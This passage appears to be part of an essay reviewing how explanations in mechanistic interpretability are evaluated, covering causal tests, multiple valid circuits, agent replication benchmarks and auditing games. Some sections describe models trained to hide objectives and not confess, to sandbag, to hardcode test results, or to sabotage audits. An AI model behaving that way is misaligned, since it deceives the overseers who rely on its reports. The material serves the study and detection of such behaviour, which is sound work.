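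If the researcher can match a formula's variables to the network's activations in any way, both formulas always pass. Suppose one layer only carries *a* and *b* forward as two numbers, and later layers compute the right answer from them. That layer hasn't computed any of the four intermediate values, but the researcher may use any reversible map from its activations to two new coordinates, one for each variable in a formula.

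She can choose a map that gives each of the four inputs its own value on both coordinates, which makes 16 possible pairs of values. The network reaches four of these pairs normally, and it already gives the right output for them. The other 12 occur only when a swap combines one input's value on the first coordinate with another input's value on the second. The map can translate each of those 12 back into any activations that lead to the output the formula requires. The map is then a lookup table with 16 entries, and she can build one for either formula. Interchange accuracy is 100% for both, but only because each map was built to produce the outputs its formula requires.

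### Matching any network to any algorithm

The lookup table is a small case of a general theorem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that for any network and any algorithm, some map matches the two perfectly, under assumptions they consider fairly weak.

The example relied on two of their assumptions, input-injectivity and output-surjectivity. Input-injectivity means that different inputs produce different hidden activations. If the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) had produced the same activations, no map could have recovered "*a* and not *b*" from them. Output-surjectivity means that the later layers can produce every output from some hidden activations, so the map can send each swapped state to activations that produce the required output. Their definition of a match also requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs on the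 inputs in question, and the map to respect the order in which the network computes things.

In practice, an explanation can score perfectly even when the network can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task. They also found maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. This is possible because the score measures only what happens after a swap, and the map can produce activations that the model would never reach by itself.

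They also repeated an earlier DAS experiment on hierarchical equality, where a network is given two pairs of items and must determine whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. In the original study, the first layer was easier to match to the proposed algorithms than later layers. With more powerful maps, that difference disappeared, and even randomly initialised networks scored above 80%. A researcher using a less powerful map could therefore mistake its limits for evidence about which layer implements the algorithm.

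### Restricting the map

Researchers could allow only simple maps, but they might then overlook real mechanisms. Most already use linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't store a separate answer for every combination. Sutter and colleagues say their result doesn't apply to linear maps, but they also cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. A more powerful map could capture that information, but it might also find mechanisms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and see no principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies a more complex map.

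A program could still train maps of increasing complexity on a model and on a copy with random weights, then report how complex a map each one needs. Sutter and colleagues found that, as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy on the indirect-object task. A trained model that needs a much simpler map than its random copy has presumably learned something relevant. This control takes little compute, but it only compares the model with a random copy, so it doesn't show which of two plausible algorithms the model learned.

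A simple map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for them to enumerate the possible explanations. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute exclusive-or. They searched it in two ways.

Researchers searched a network for every subset of neurons and connections that could compute exclusive-or with everything else removed, and found 85 of these perfect circuits. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each neuron in a circuit, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

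The researchers started with two candidate formulas for exclusive-or and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate values. They didn't use a flexible map to transform the activations first, but still found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula. They could have tried many more formulas, since 56 versions fit within the depth they considered.

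As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation of one circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations, so a researcher who only wanted to know the algorithm would count fewer. Exclusive-or also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases that could expose a wrong explanation. When the team trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models use their neurons for far more tasks, so the problem could be milder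 for them.

The problem of multiple valid circuits persists in a somewhat larger network. Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone. Each of these can complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers. Nobody can enumerate the circuits in a language model, but the team reasonably argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

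### Is there one underlying explanation?

Several explanations can pass the same test without being equally true, because the test may be too weak to tell them apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches this account.

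They make this fairly precise. At each layer *i*, the explanation implies activations *s*ᵢ and the model has activations *x*ᵢ. The explanation is faithful over a set of data to the extent that *s*ᵢ is close to *x*ᵢ at every layer. A program can easily compute that distance when an explanation specifies its activations. But the overlap formula only specifies that "*a* or *b*" equals 1, not which neuron represents it or whether that neuron's value should then be 0.7 or 3.2. Somebody has to choose a map from the formula to the model's activations, and that choice reintroduces the freedom that let both formulas pass.

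Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is something for an explanation to be faithful to by adapting Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" defence of scientific realism. Putnam argued that if scientific theories were far from the truth, their success at predicting new observations would be a miracle, so it is more reasonable to believe that they are approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. First, networks predict new data so well that their internal structures probably correspond to something in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation successfully predicts a network's activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations work as representations, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

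Activations count as a representation of a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and patching can make the model treat an input without the property as if it had it. Programs can check all three conditions for a given property by training a classifier, ablating the information and patching it in. These checks would catch the toy layer with the diagonal direction if researchers applied them to each activation separately, because the model never uses the activation that carries the name.

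The argument gives a good reason to take a successful explanation seriously, especially one that predicts things nobody used to build it. It is much less convincing as a reason to think the explanation is unique, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi assert without a separate argument. When two incompatible explanations both predict every layer successfully, the success of each would be equally miraculous if it were false, so the argument can't favour either. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

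The full record of every calculation a network performs on an input is certainly a unique explanation of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and point out that it is too long to teach anyone much. A useful explanation leaves most of the record out, and there may be several good ways to do so. They accept that the best level of detail depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. Perhaps useful summaries are not unique, but a researcher comparing two of them still needs a way to choose.

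They also acknowledge that current statistical tests may be much too weak to show that an explanation is faithful. They mean the tests by Shi and colleagues (2024), which check whether a circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether the rest of the model matters, and whether every part of the circuit is needed. A program can run all of these tests, and they would catch many bad circuits, but concluding that an explanation is true because it passes them still requires a philosophical argument.

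### Ranking the explanations that pass

Scientists often have to use qualities such as simplicity to choose between theories that fit the same data. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by the same two researchers, proposes doing this in interpretability. It begins with two research teams that had analysed small networks trained on the same algorithmic task. Their published explanations looked valid but described mechanisms that were inconsistent with each other.

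Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect a long list of explanatory virtues, which are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give formulas for most of them. For an explanation *E*, some of the main ones are:

- **Accuracy**: the probability that *E* gives to the data researchers used to develop it.
- **Fruitfulness**: the probability that *E* gives to data they collected afterwards.
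- **Co-explanation**: log [*P*(all the data given *E*) / product of *P*(each observation given *E*)], which measures how well *E* connects separate observations.
- **Simplicity**: the number of entities *E* posits, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- **Being hard to vary**: no small edit to *E* raises log(accuracy) minus complexity.

For example, if an explanation gives two observations a probability of 0.5 each, and a probability of 0.5 that both occur together, its co-explanation is log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or 1 bit. A program can compute this, along with accuracy and fruitfulness, as long as the explanation assigns probabilities to observations. Most explanations of circuits don't, so a researcher has to add an assumption about how much noise to expect. Fruitfulness is probably the most useful score for choosing between rival explanations, because researchers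 can't tune an explanation to results they haven't seen.

Which of two explanations of the same network is simpler depends on the language they are written in. The overlap formula for exclusive-or uses four operations ("or", "and", "not", "and") and the one-sided formula uses five, so the overlap formula is simpler by that count. If "*x* and not *y*" counts as a single gate, both formulas need three gates. But the one-sided formula then uses fewer kinds of gate (two rather than three), so it is simpler by that measure.

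The most general measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, avoids some of this arbitrariness, but no algorithm can compute it in every case. A program can score the version of simplicity used in compact proofs, which judges an explanation by how short a proof of the model's accuracy it makes possible. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations. They question whether researchers should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node than its rival, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates to a single explanation.

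Other explanatory virtues require human judgment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value explanations that appeal to general laws about neural networks, but a person has to decide whether a regularity is a law or a coincidence. An explanation's prior probability depends on background beliefs, which differ between researchers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate methods with ticks, circles and crosses. In their comparison, circuit analysis does well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification, because researchers usually explain each circuit separately and rarely look for what it shares with others.

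A program could therefore score every explanation that passes the causal tests on many of the virtues, but combining those scores into one ranking requires weights, as it did for behaviours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues, which is sensible but remains a matter of judgement.

### Doing without a unique answer

Perhaps researchers don't need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view sympathetically. On this view, if an explanation predicts what a model will do and helps people control it, researchers may not care whether another would do equally well. A program can score predictions and interventions directly, so this reply leaves less room for dispute than the others.

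Whether an explanation is good enough depends on whether it and the other surviving explanations disagree about anything that matters. Anyone who only wants to predict the output of an exclusive-or network can use either formula. But an engineer might want the network to stop responding when *a* alone is 1. If the network uses the one-sided formula, she can disable the neuron for "*a* and not *b*" without affecting the other case. If it uses the overlap formula, no such neuron exists, and disabling the one she has mislabelled will have a different effect. A program could find interventions where the surviving explanations make different predictions and run those first. This can settle disagreements only among explanations that someone has proposed.

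Current practice is some way from this. Barez and colleagues say that the field still lacks standardised evaluation. Different methods use incompatible metrics, published results often cover favourable examples, and many papers omit simple baselines. They propose that researchers report five things together:

1. whether the importance a method assigns to each part matches the measured effect of intervening on it;
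2. how much of the behaviour the explanation covers;
3. whether the result survives a new random seed, different settings or reworded prompts;
4. whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
5. whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model.

A program can compute the first four once someone has chosen the metrics, thresholds and comparison behaviours. The survey says that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that its metrics are not the only correct ones. The fifth needs human participants, so it is slow and expensive.

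This would be a real improvement, particularly the advice to compare each circuit with random sets of parts of the same size, which would expose a test that almost anything can pass. But none of the five measures counts how many rival explanations would score equally well. Stability across random seeds comes closest, but a strongly biased search method could return the same one of the 159 matches every time. Méloux and colleagues could count the others because their networks had only a handful of neurons, whereas in a language model someone has to think of a rival explanation before a program can test it.

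## Can published expert explanations serve as the answer key?

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model's behaviour that would pass the causal tests, but for a few behaviours, researchers have published one careful explanation. A lab could give a research agent the same circuit and check whether it reaches the published conclusions. Benchmarks in machine-learning engineering and astrophysics already grade agents on whether they can replicate published work. Haklay and colleagues tried this with circuit analysis and found that an agent's agreement or disagreement with a paper is weak evidence of whether its explanation is correct.

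### Six circuits and a judge

In each of the six published analyses the team used, people had sorted a circuit's components into groups and described what each group does.

| Task | Example prompt | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "… John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
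| Acronyms | "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | "… What color is the pencil?" | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | "The apple is in box C … Box C contains the" | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one component at a time. It starts with 20 example prompts, the position in the text to look at, and some initial measurements. It can then request attention weights, activation patching and a "logit lens", which converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next word. After an average of 4.5 rounds of hypotheses and experiments, it submits a short description of the component. Claude then groups the components based on these descriptions, without running more experiments.

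An LLM judge, GPT-5, reads each description and picks the closest match among the published descriptions for that circuit. The study reports three measures:

- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose description the judge matches to the right published group.
- **Cluster functionality accuracy** does the same for the agent's group descriptions. For each of the agent's groups, it takes the share of members that belong to the published group the judge picked, then averages over the groups.
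- **Component assignment accuracy** compares the groupings without the judge. A program pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that they overlap as much as possible, then counts the components that fall in matching groups. If the experts split six heads into ABC and DEF, and the agent splits them into AB and CDEF, the score is five out of six.

The agent scored fairly well, though it usually fell short of full agreement. But a much simpler one-shot baseline did about as well. In the baseline, Claude received a fixed batch of results from the same tools, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and had to write a description straight away. Either the agent learned little from its follow-up experiments, or the measures couldn't detect what it learned.

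The measures are coarse. In the greater-than circuit, one published group consists of all four MLPs and the other of all eight heads, so an agent could get a perfect assignment score just by telling MLPs from heads.

### Mistakes and gaps in the answer key

An earlier study had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning one that copies information from each token to the one after it. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this behavior. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

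This doesn't make the label plainly wrong, since 42% is a strong tendency for a head that can attend to many tokens in a long text, and the original study was about sentences with indirect objects. But the label doesn't specify whether the head attends to the previous token always, usually, or only when the task requires it. If an agent accurately reports the exceptions, the judge may match its description to another group.

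The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem of this kind. Forty of its heads are labelled "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the end. In a check on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object more than half the time. One head, 14.13, did so in 2% of cases. For five others, the word their output most favoured was usually a wrong object from the same prompt. The label may describe what the heads achieve together, but it is often misleading as an answer key for individual heads.

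In some cases, the team judged the automated descriptions more accurate than the published ones. When agents are scored on replication, these more accurate descriptions count as errors. This will happen more often as agents get better, so the measure is least reliable for agents that can improve on the papers.

### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Scoring by replication also doesn't measure how an agent reached its conclusion. While studying head 9.9, a name mover in the indirect-object circuit, the agent went beyond the prompts it was given and tried other verbs, a sentence with three people, and one in which a company sends a proposal to a client. It concluded that the head works only for human names and encodes a position in the sentence rather than the identity of a particular name.

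The first of these claims would be a useful refinement if true. The second fits badly with the finding by Wang and colleagues that the head copies whatever name it attends to. Neither is likely to affect the score, because the judge can only choose among six published descriptions and "name mover" is clearly the closest. The agent therefore gets the same mark whether its extra tests were sound or misleading, and the one-shot system could get that mark without running any.

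A system could match a published explanation from memory without running any experiments. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the indirect-object circuit without web access, it listed 16 of the 18 heads under their published roles and wrongly added two more to one group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

The agent's ordinary work did not reveal the memorisation. Claude never said it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the paper's terminology, although one from the one-shot system included the phrase "name mover". Its answers also contained mistakes, which might suggest that it had worked them out rather than recalled them. Haklay and colleagues warn that memorisation is easy to miss without a direct test.

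Testing a single task for recall isn't enough, because recall can vary greatly between papers. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, used a language model to search 72 attempts for details that the agents hadn't been given. The model flagged 7 attempts as clear recall and 17 as suggestive of recall. Of these 24 attempts, 17 involved just one of the three tools.

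An agent can also guess well without remembering anything. Claude said it didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit and couldn't name any of its heads, but it proposed that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads store the link, and late heads look up the box in the question and copy the object. This is vaguer than the published account but broadly consistent with it. Anyone who knows what attention heads usually do could probably guess something similar, and the judge only has to choose among four descriptions.

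### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether the agent was using its experiments or its memory, the team corrupted the results of the experiments. For each result on the indirect-object task, a program made a second version with the numbers randomly shuffled, then gave the agent a mixture:

(1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

At *α* = 0 the agent sees the real data, and at *α* = 1 it sees only shuffled numbers. Both systems got much worse once *α* rose above 0.7. An agent reciting the paper should have an accuracy that barely depends on *α*, so memory alone can't explain their scores.

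Below that level, accuracy hardly fell, which is harder to interpret. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, but it may also have detected the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the correct name in every prompt. At *α* = 0.6, the correct name keeps about 0.35 and some random token gets about 0.52, so in a single prompt the random token looks more important. But if the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak moves while the real one stays on the correct name, so an agent that compares ten prompts could still find it.

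Memory may still have helped the agent, even though its accuracy dropped at high noise. An agent that remembers the paper may think of the right hypothesis immediately and then find real evidence for it. With shuffled data, the same agent could abandon a correct memory. In both cases its accuracy would depend on the data, as the test found, but it might have done much worse on a circuit it had never read about. A circuit that was unpublished when the model's training ended would give a cleaner comparison. However, few circuits have been analysed, and each new one is suitable only until a later model trains on the paper.

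### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a replacement that doesn't need an answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged. A head's weights come in two parts, one that determines where it attends (KQ) and one that determines what it writes (OV). A program swaps the KQ parts of two heads, measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move, and then does the same for the OV parts. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is the average of the two effects:

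dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ [√JSD(KQ swapped) + √JSD(OV swapped)]

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after the swap, and *M* is their average, the JSD is ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*). It is zero when the swap doesn't change the probabilities. The team measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts.

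These distances can score a grouping. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A head at a distance of 0.2 from its own group and 0.4 from the nearest other group scores 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average silhouette score for each kind of grouping. The last column gives the rank correlation, across runs, between the silhouette score and agreement with the published groups.

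| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (mean) | One-shot groups (mean) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.739 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.034 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.506 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.318 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.378 |

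Published groups scored better than random ones on every task, which is good evidence that the distance reflects real structure. A correlation of 0.739 means that, of two runs on the GPT-2 task, the one with the better silhouette score also agreed better with the paper about 87% of the time, ignoring ties. For Pythia, the correlation of 0.034 corresponds to 52%, or about chance. This value may be low because four of the seven published groups in that circuit contain a single head, and a group of one has no internal distances to measure. Greater-than is missing from the table, but the test would be of little use there because all its heads belong to one group.

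A good silhouette score is evidence that the heads in a group are interchangeable on the prompts tested, but it isn't evidence about what they do, because the calculation never uses the descriptions. An agent that grouped the heads perfectly would get the same score even if it swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, or if every description were nonsense.

The test could also miss shared functions. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 of GPT-2 small both detect repeated names, but they read the residual stream at different stages of processing, so swapping their weights might disrupt the model anyway. When a published grouping scores close to zero, as it does for coloured objects, the experts may have grouped the heads badly or the distance may be a poor measure of function in that circuit, and we can't tell which from the score. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof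 of concept, useful mainly for choosing the most coherent of several runs.

### Building the answer in

Researchers can avoid relying on published opinion by building test cases whose answers they already know. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions for agents to investigate, including numerical formulas, string operations and imitation neurons. An agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the rule. One imitation neuron responds to road transport. An agent running on GPT-4 got high values for "car" and "bus", almost none for "boat" and only 0.13 for "train", but still concluded that the neuron detects ground transportation. With a real neuron, nobody could have been sure that this was a mistake. GPT-4, the best model in the study, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, though current models would presumably do better.

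The known answers in *FIND* describe only behaviour. Its imitation neurons are a language model, Vicuna-13B, following an instruction to rate how closely a word relates to a concept. An agent can recover the instruction exactly without learning anything about how Vicuna carries it out.

Other projects build the mechanism as well. *Tracr* (2023) compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its designers know what every part does. The resulting networks look very unnatural, with most weights at zero. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same programs. The training used interchange interventions and rewarded the network for matching the program's output, and it penalised the network if parts outside the planned circuit affected the answer. These networks have a known circuit and more realistic weights.

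*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 of these transformers and left out the indirect-object task because of the memorisation problem. The best agent chose the right role from a list of five for 79% of components, while always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. Its written descriptions did less well, scoring 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents' first hypotheses were usually reasonable. They more often failed later, by planning incomplete tests or writing code that crashed.

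The way researchers train a known answer into a model affects how easily others can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still revealed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the team worked it into a realistic stage of the original training than when they added it afterwards, which is the usual practice.

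A correct answer on a built model therefore shows that a method can find a mechanism somebody put there. Concluding that the method is also right about a naturally trained model requires two assumptions. The first is that the two models are alike in whatever made the method work, but the cake-baking models differed a great deal even though they behaved alike. The second is that the natural model has a single mechanism to find. The transformers in *InterpBench* have one because their training penalised departures from it. Ordinary language models aren't trained this way, and incompatible explanations of them may pass the same tests. Barez and colleagues still list whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth as an open question. An agent that succeeds on built circuits deserves more trust than one that fails on them, but its account of head 9.9 still needs evidence from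 GPT-2.

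## Can usefulness or compression replace a judgement of truth?

Researchers have no answer key for head 9.9, and several incompatible accounts of it may pass the causal tests. They could score explanations on something a true explanation should provide, rather than on truth itself. People who understand a model should do better at practical tasks that involve it and should be able to describe it briefly, and a program can measure both.

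### Scoring a method on unseen tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team picks a proxy task for each project. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* would use a whole collection of tasks to reward agents for inventing interpretability methods. The protocol works like this:

1. A research agent writes an interpretability method in code. It can practise on some tasks but never sees the ones that count.
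2. The method processes the target model once and stores the result, much as training an SAE produces a dictionary. The computing for this step doesn't count against the method.
3. A second agent attempts each held-out task twice, once with the stored result and once without it.
4. A program compares the two attempts. The reward rises with the gain in accuracy and with the computing saved.
5. The research agent trains on the average reward over all the held-out tasks, and the loop repeats.

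Hiding the tasks is the most important part. If the research agent knew the test was about buggy code, it could train a small classifier to detect buggy code and learn nothing else about the model. A result that has to help with unknown tasks should capture structure that many tasks share.

The author suggests tasks such as estimating how well a model would do with the best possible prompt, or finding the point in a long answer where the model has effectively settled on its conclusion. The answer to each task must be hard to predict from behaviour and easy to check, and knowledge of the model's internals must be able, in principle, to speed up finding it. Finding the true answer may take a brute-force search over many prompts, but a lab can run that search once and reuse the answer for every method it tests. The author thinks about 25 tasks would be enough, none scored by an LLM judge.

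This makes a method's usefulness verifiable, but people still have to decide how heavily to penalize computing use. Suppose the second agent gets 60% on a task without help, using 100 units of computing. One method raises this to 70% but uses 150 units, while another reaches only 62% but uses 20. Which method is better depends on how many units a percentage point is worth. The author concedes that the formula might work only when precisely tuned, and that tuning it by trial and error could take too many resources.

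The choice of tasks matters even more. The author expects methods developed this way to help distinguish sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, from ordinary failure, because both involve the structures that produce the model's abilities. These methods might not help find a model scheming towards a distant goal if that goal extends far beyond anything in the training tasks.

The author also estimates what a successful search would find, assuming it produces methods far better than any that people have developed:

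| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| A full translation of the network into concepts that match ours | 5% |
| Better versions of circuits or features that account for much of the model's performance | 35% |
| A collection of task-specific helper networks that gives researchers no systematic insight | 25% |
| Pure optimisation methods that beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

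The third and fourth outcomes total 40%, the same as the first two. So even an advocate of the protocol thinks excellent scores are about as likely to come without understanding as with it. A commenter pointed out that the stored result need not be interpretable. The author agreed that it might not be interpretability in the current sense, but kept the word for lack of a better one.

The post doesn't test the protocol. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that score existing tools by how much they help someone investigate a model.

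### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams succeeded in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, where the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. In a later game, by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only prompt the models failed to identify which ones were sandbagging.

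These games have a clear winner, but they need skilled people, who can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore used AI agents as the investigators. Agents can repeat a game as often as needed, so researchers can change one tool at a time and see whether the success rate changes.

Sheshadri and colleagues did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and was also trained not to confess it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. The agent succeeded if a language model judged that at least one guess matched the planted behaviour.

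With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box tool that used only the model's inputs and outputs, raised this to 58.0%. A helper model wrote varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, did worse than the best black-box tools. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

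SAEs were occasionally useful. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they helped the agent find the bias in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But with the best black-box tool, the agent found it in 15 runs.

A low score doesn't show that a tool's output is useless, because the agent also has to use it well. On a model that cheated at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE correctly flagged features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

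Winning also doesn't require explaining the mechanism. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When a tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to find the favouritism without learning how the model produces it.

### Predicting decisions from the inside

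A white-box tool can also appear to work when the agent could have got the same answer by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark designed to rule this out. The team trained 720 copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a random rule that used between one and four of them. Some copies explained their rule accurately, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule.

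An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, along with one tool's output on the same ten inputs, and had to predict 90 more. The score was the share it got right, so no judge was involved. For the group of models that explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. For the other two groups, gradient-based tools, which estimate how much a small change in each input would affect the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

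Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool's scores track. Gradient scores tend to be high for the information that drives the decision. The other tools' scores mostly reflect which pieces of information are present and their values, whether or not the rule uses them.

The researchers also ran an automated search for better methods, similar to the held-out-task protocol but smaller. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, the search had found only modest improvements on gradients.

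They prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information, in nats, that the tool's output carries about the model's answer beyond what the agent already knows. The limit applies to an agent that makes the best possible use of what it sees. By this formula, a gain of five points requires only 0.005 nats, or less than a hundredth of a bit, so a tool can produce a respectable gain while revealing very little. Even a perfect score would show only that the agent knows the rule, because the agent could predict all 90 decisions without knowing which layers compare a car's price with a threshold.

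These verdicts also depend on how researchers train the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that Zhong's training had damaged the models in other ways. On average, the copies they examined kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. They retrained 80 of the copies on pairs of better and worse answers, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the copies whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens's poor result came partly from the models it was tested on.

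Szablewski and colleagues found a similar problem when they passed a quirk from one model to another by training the second model on answers from the first. The quirk was usually much harder to find in the second model with their tools, even though they had tried to make both models show it equally often. No ranking of training methods held across all the quirks, tools and types of model they tested.

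Auditing has had some success on models closer to deployment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing its models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide their sabotage, and the test covered only five models. The result is good evidence that the whole procedure can catch obvious sabotage, but much weaker evidence for any explanation of what happens inside the models.

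### Counting bits

The second approach is to reward short explanations. Suppose a model reads ten switches, each on or off, and answers yes or no. There are 1,024 possible inputs, so listing every answer takes 1,024 bits. Now suppose somebody finds a rule that takes 40 bits to write down and gives the right answer on all but 16 inputs. There are about 2¹¹⁶ ways to choose 16 inputs out of 1,024, so it takes about 116 bits to say which ones are exceptions. The total is

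40 + log₂(number of ways to choose 16 from 1,024) ≈ 40 + 116 = 156 bits

Stating the number of exceptions would add at most 10 more. Either way, the rule has removed most of the description's length, and a program can confirm this without anyone judging whether the rule is a good explanation.

The result depends on the language used to write the rules. A rival rule might take 60 bits and have 12 exceptions, for a total of about 151 bits, 5 fewer than the first rule. Another language might have a single symbol for a concept that only the first rule uses, which would shorten that rule to 25 bits and its total to 141, 10 fewer than the rival's. The model's answers are the same in both cases. A language designed for the purpose could even have one symbol for the entire list of 1,024 answers.

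Information theorists have a partial answer. A program that translates between two general-purpose languages has a fixed length, so the choice of language can change any total by only a fixed amount. That amount becomes relatively unimportant with enough data, but it can easily be hundreds of bits, and the two rules here differ by 5 bits. Researchers have the same problem when they use description length to compare SAE dictionaries.

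A more basic problem is that the 156 bits describe only the model's answers, not its internal workings. The two formulas for exclusive-or give identical answers, so counting bits would favour whichever formula is shorter in the chosen language, even if the network uses the other one.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical approaches to AI safety, has a way of counting bits that takes the network's structure into account. It measures how surprising a behaviour remains once somebody has pointed out facts about the network:

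total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

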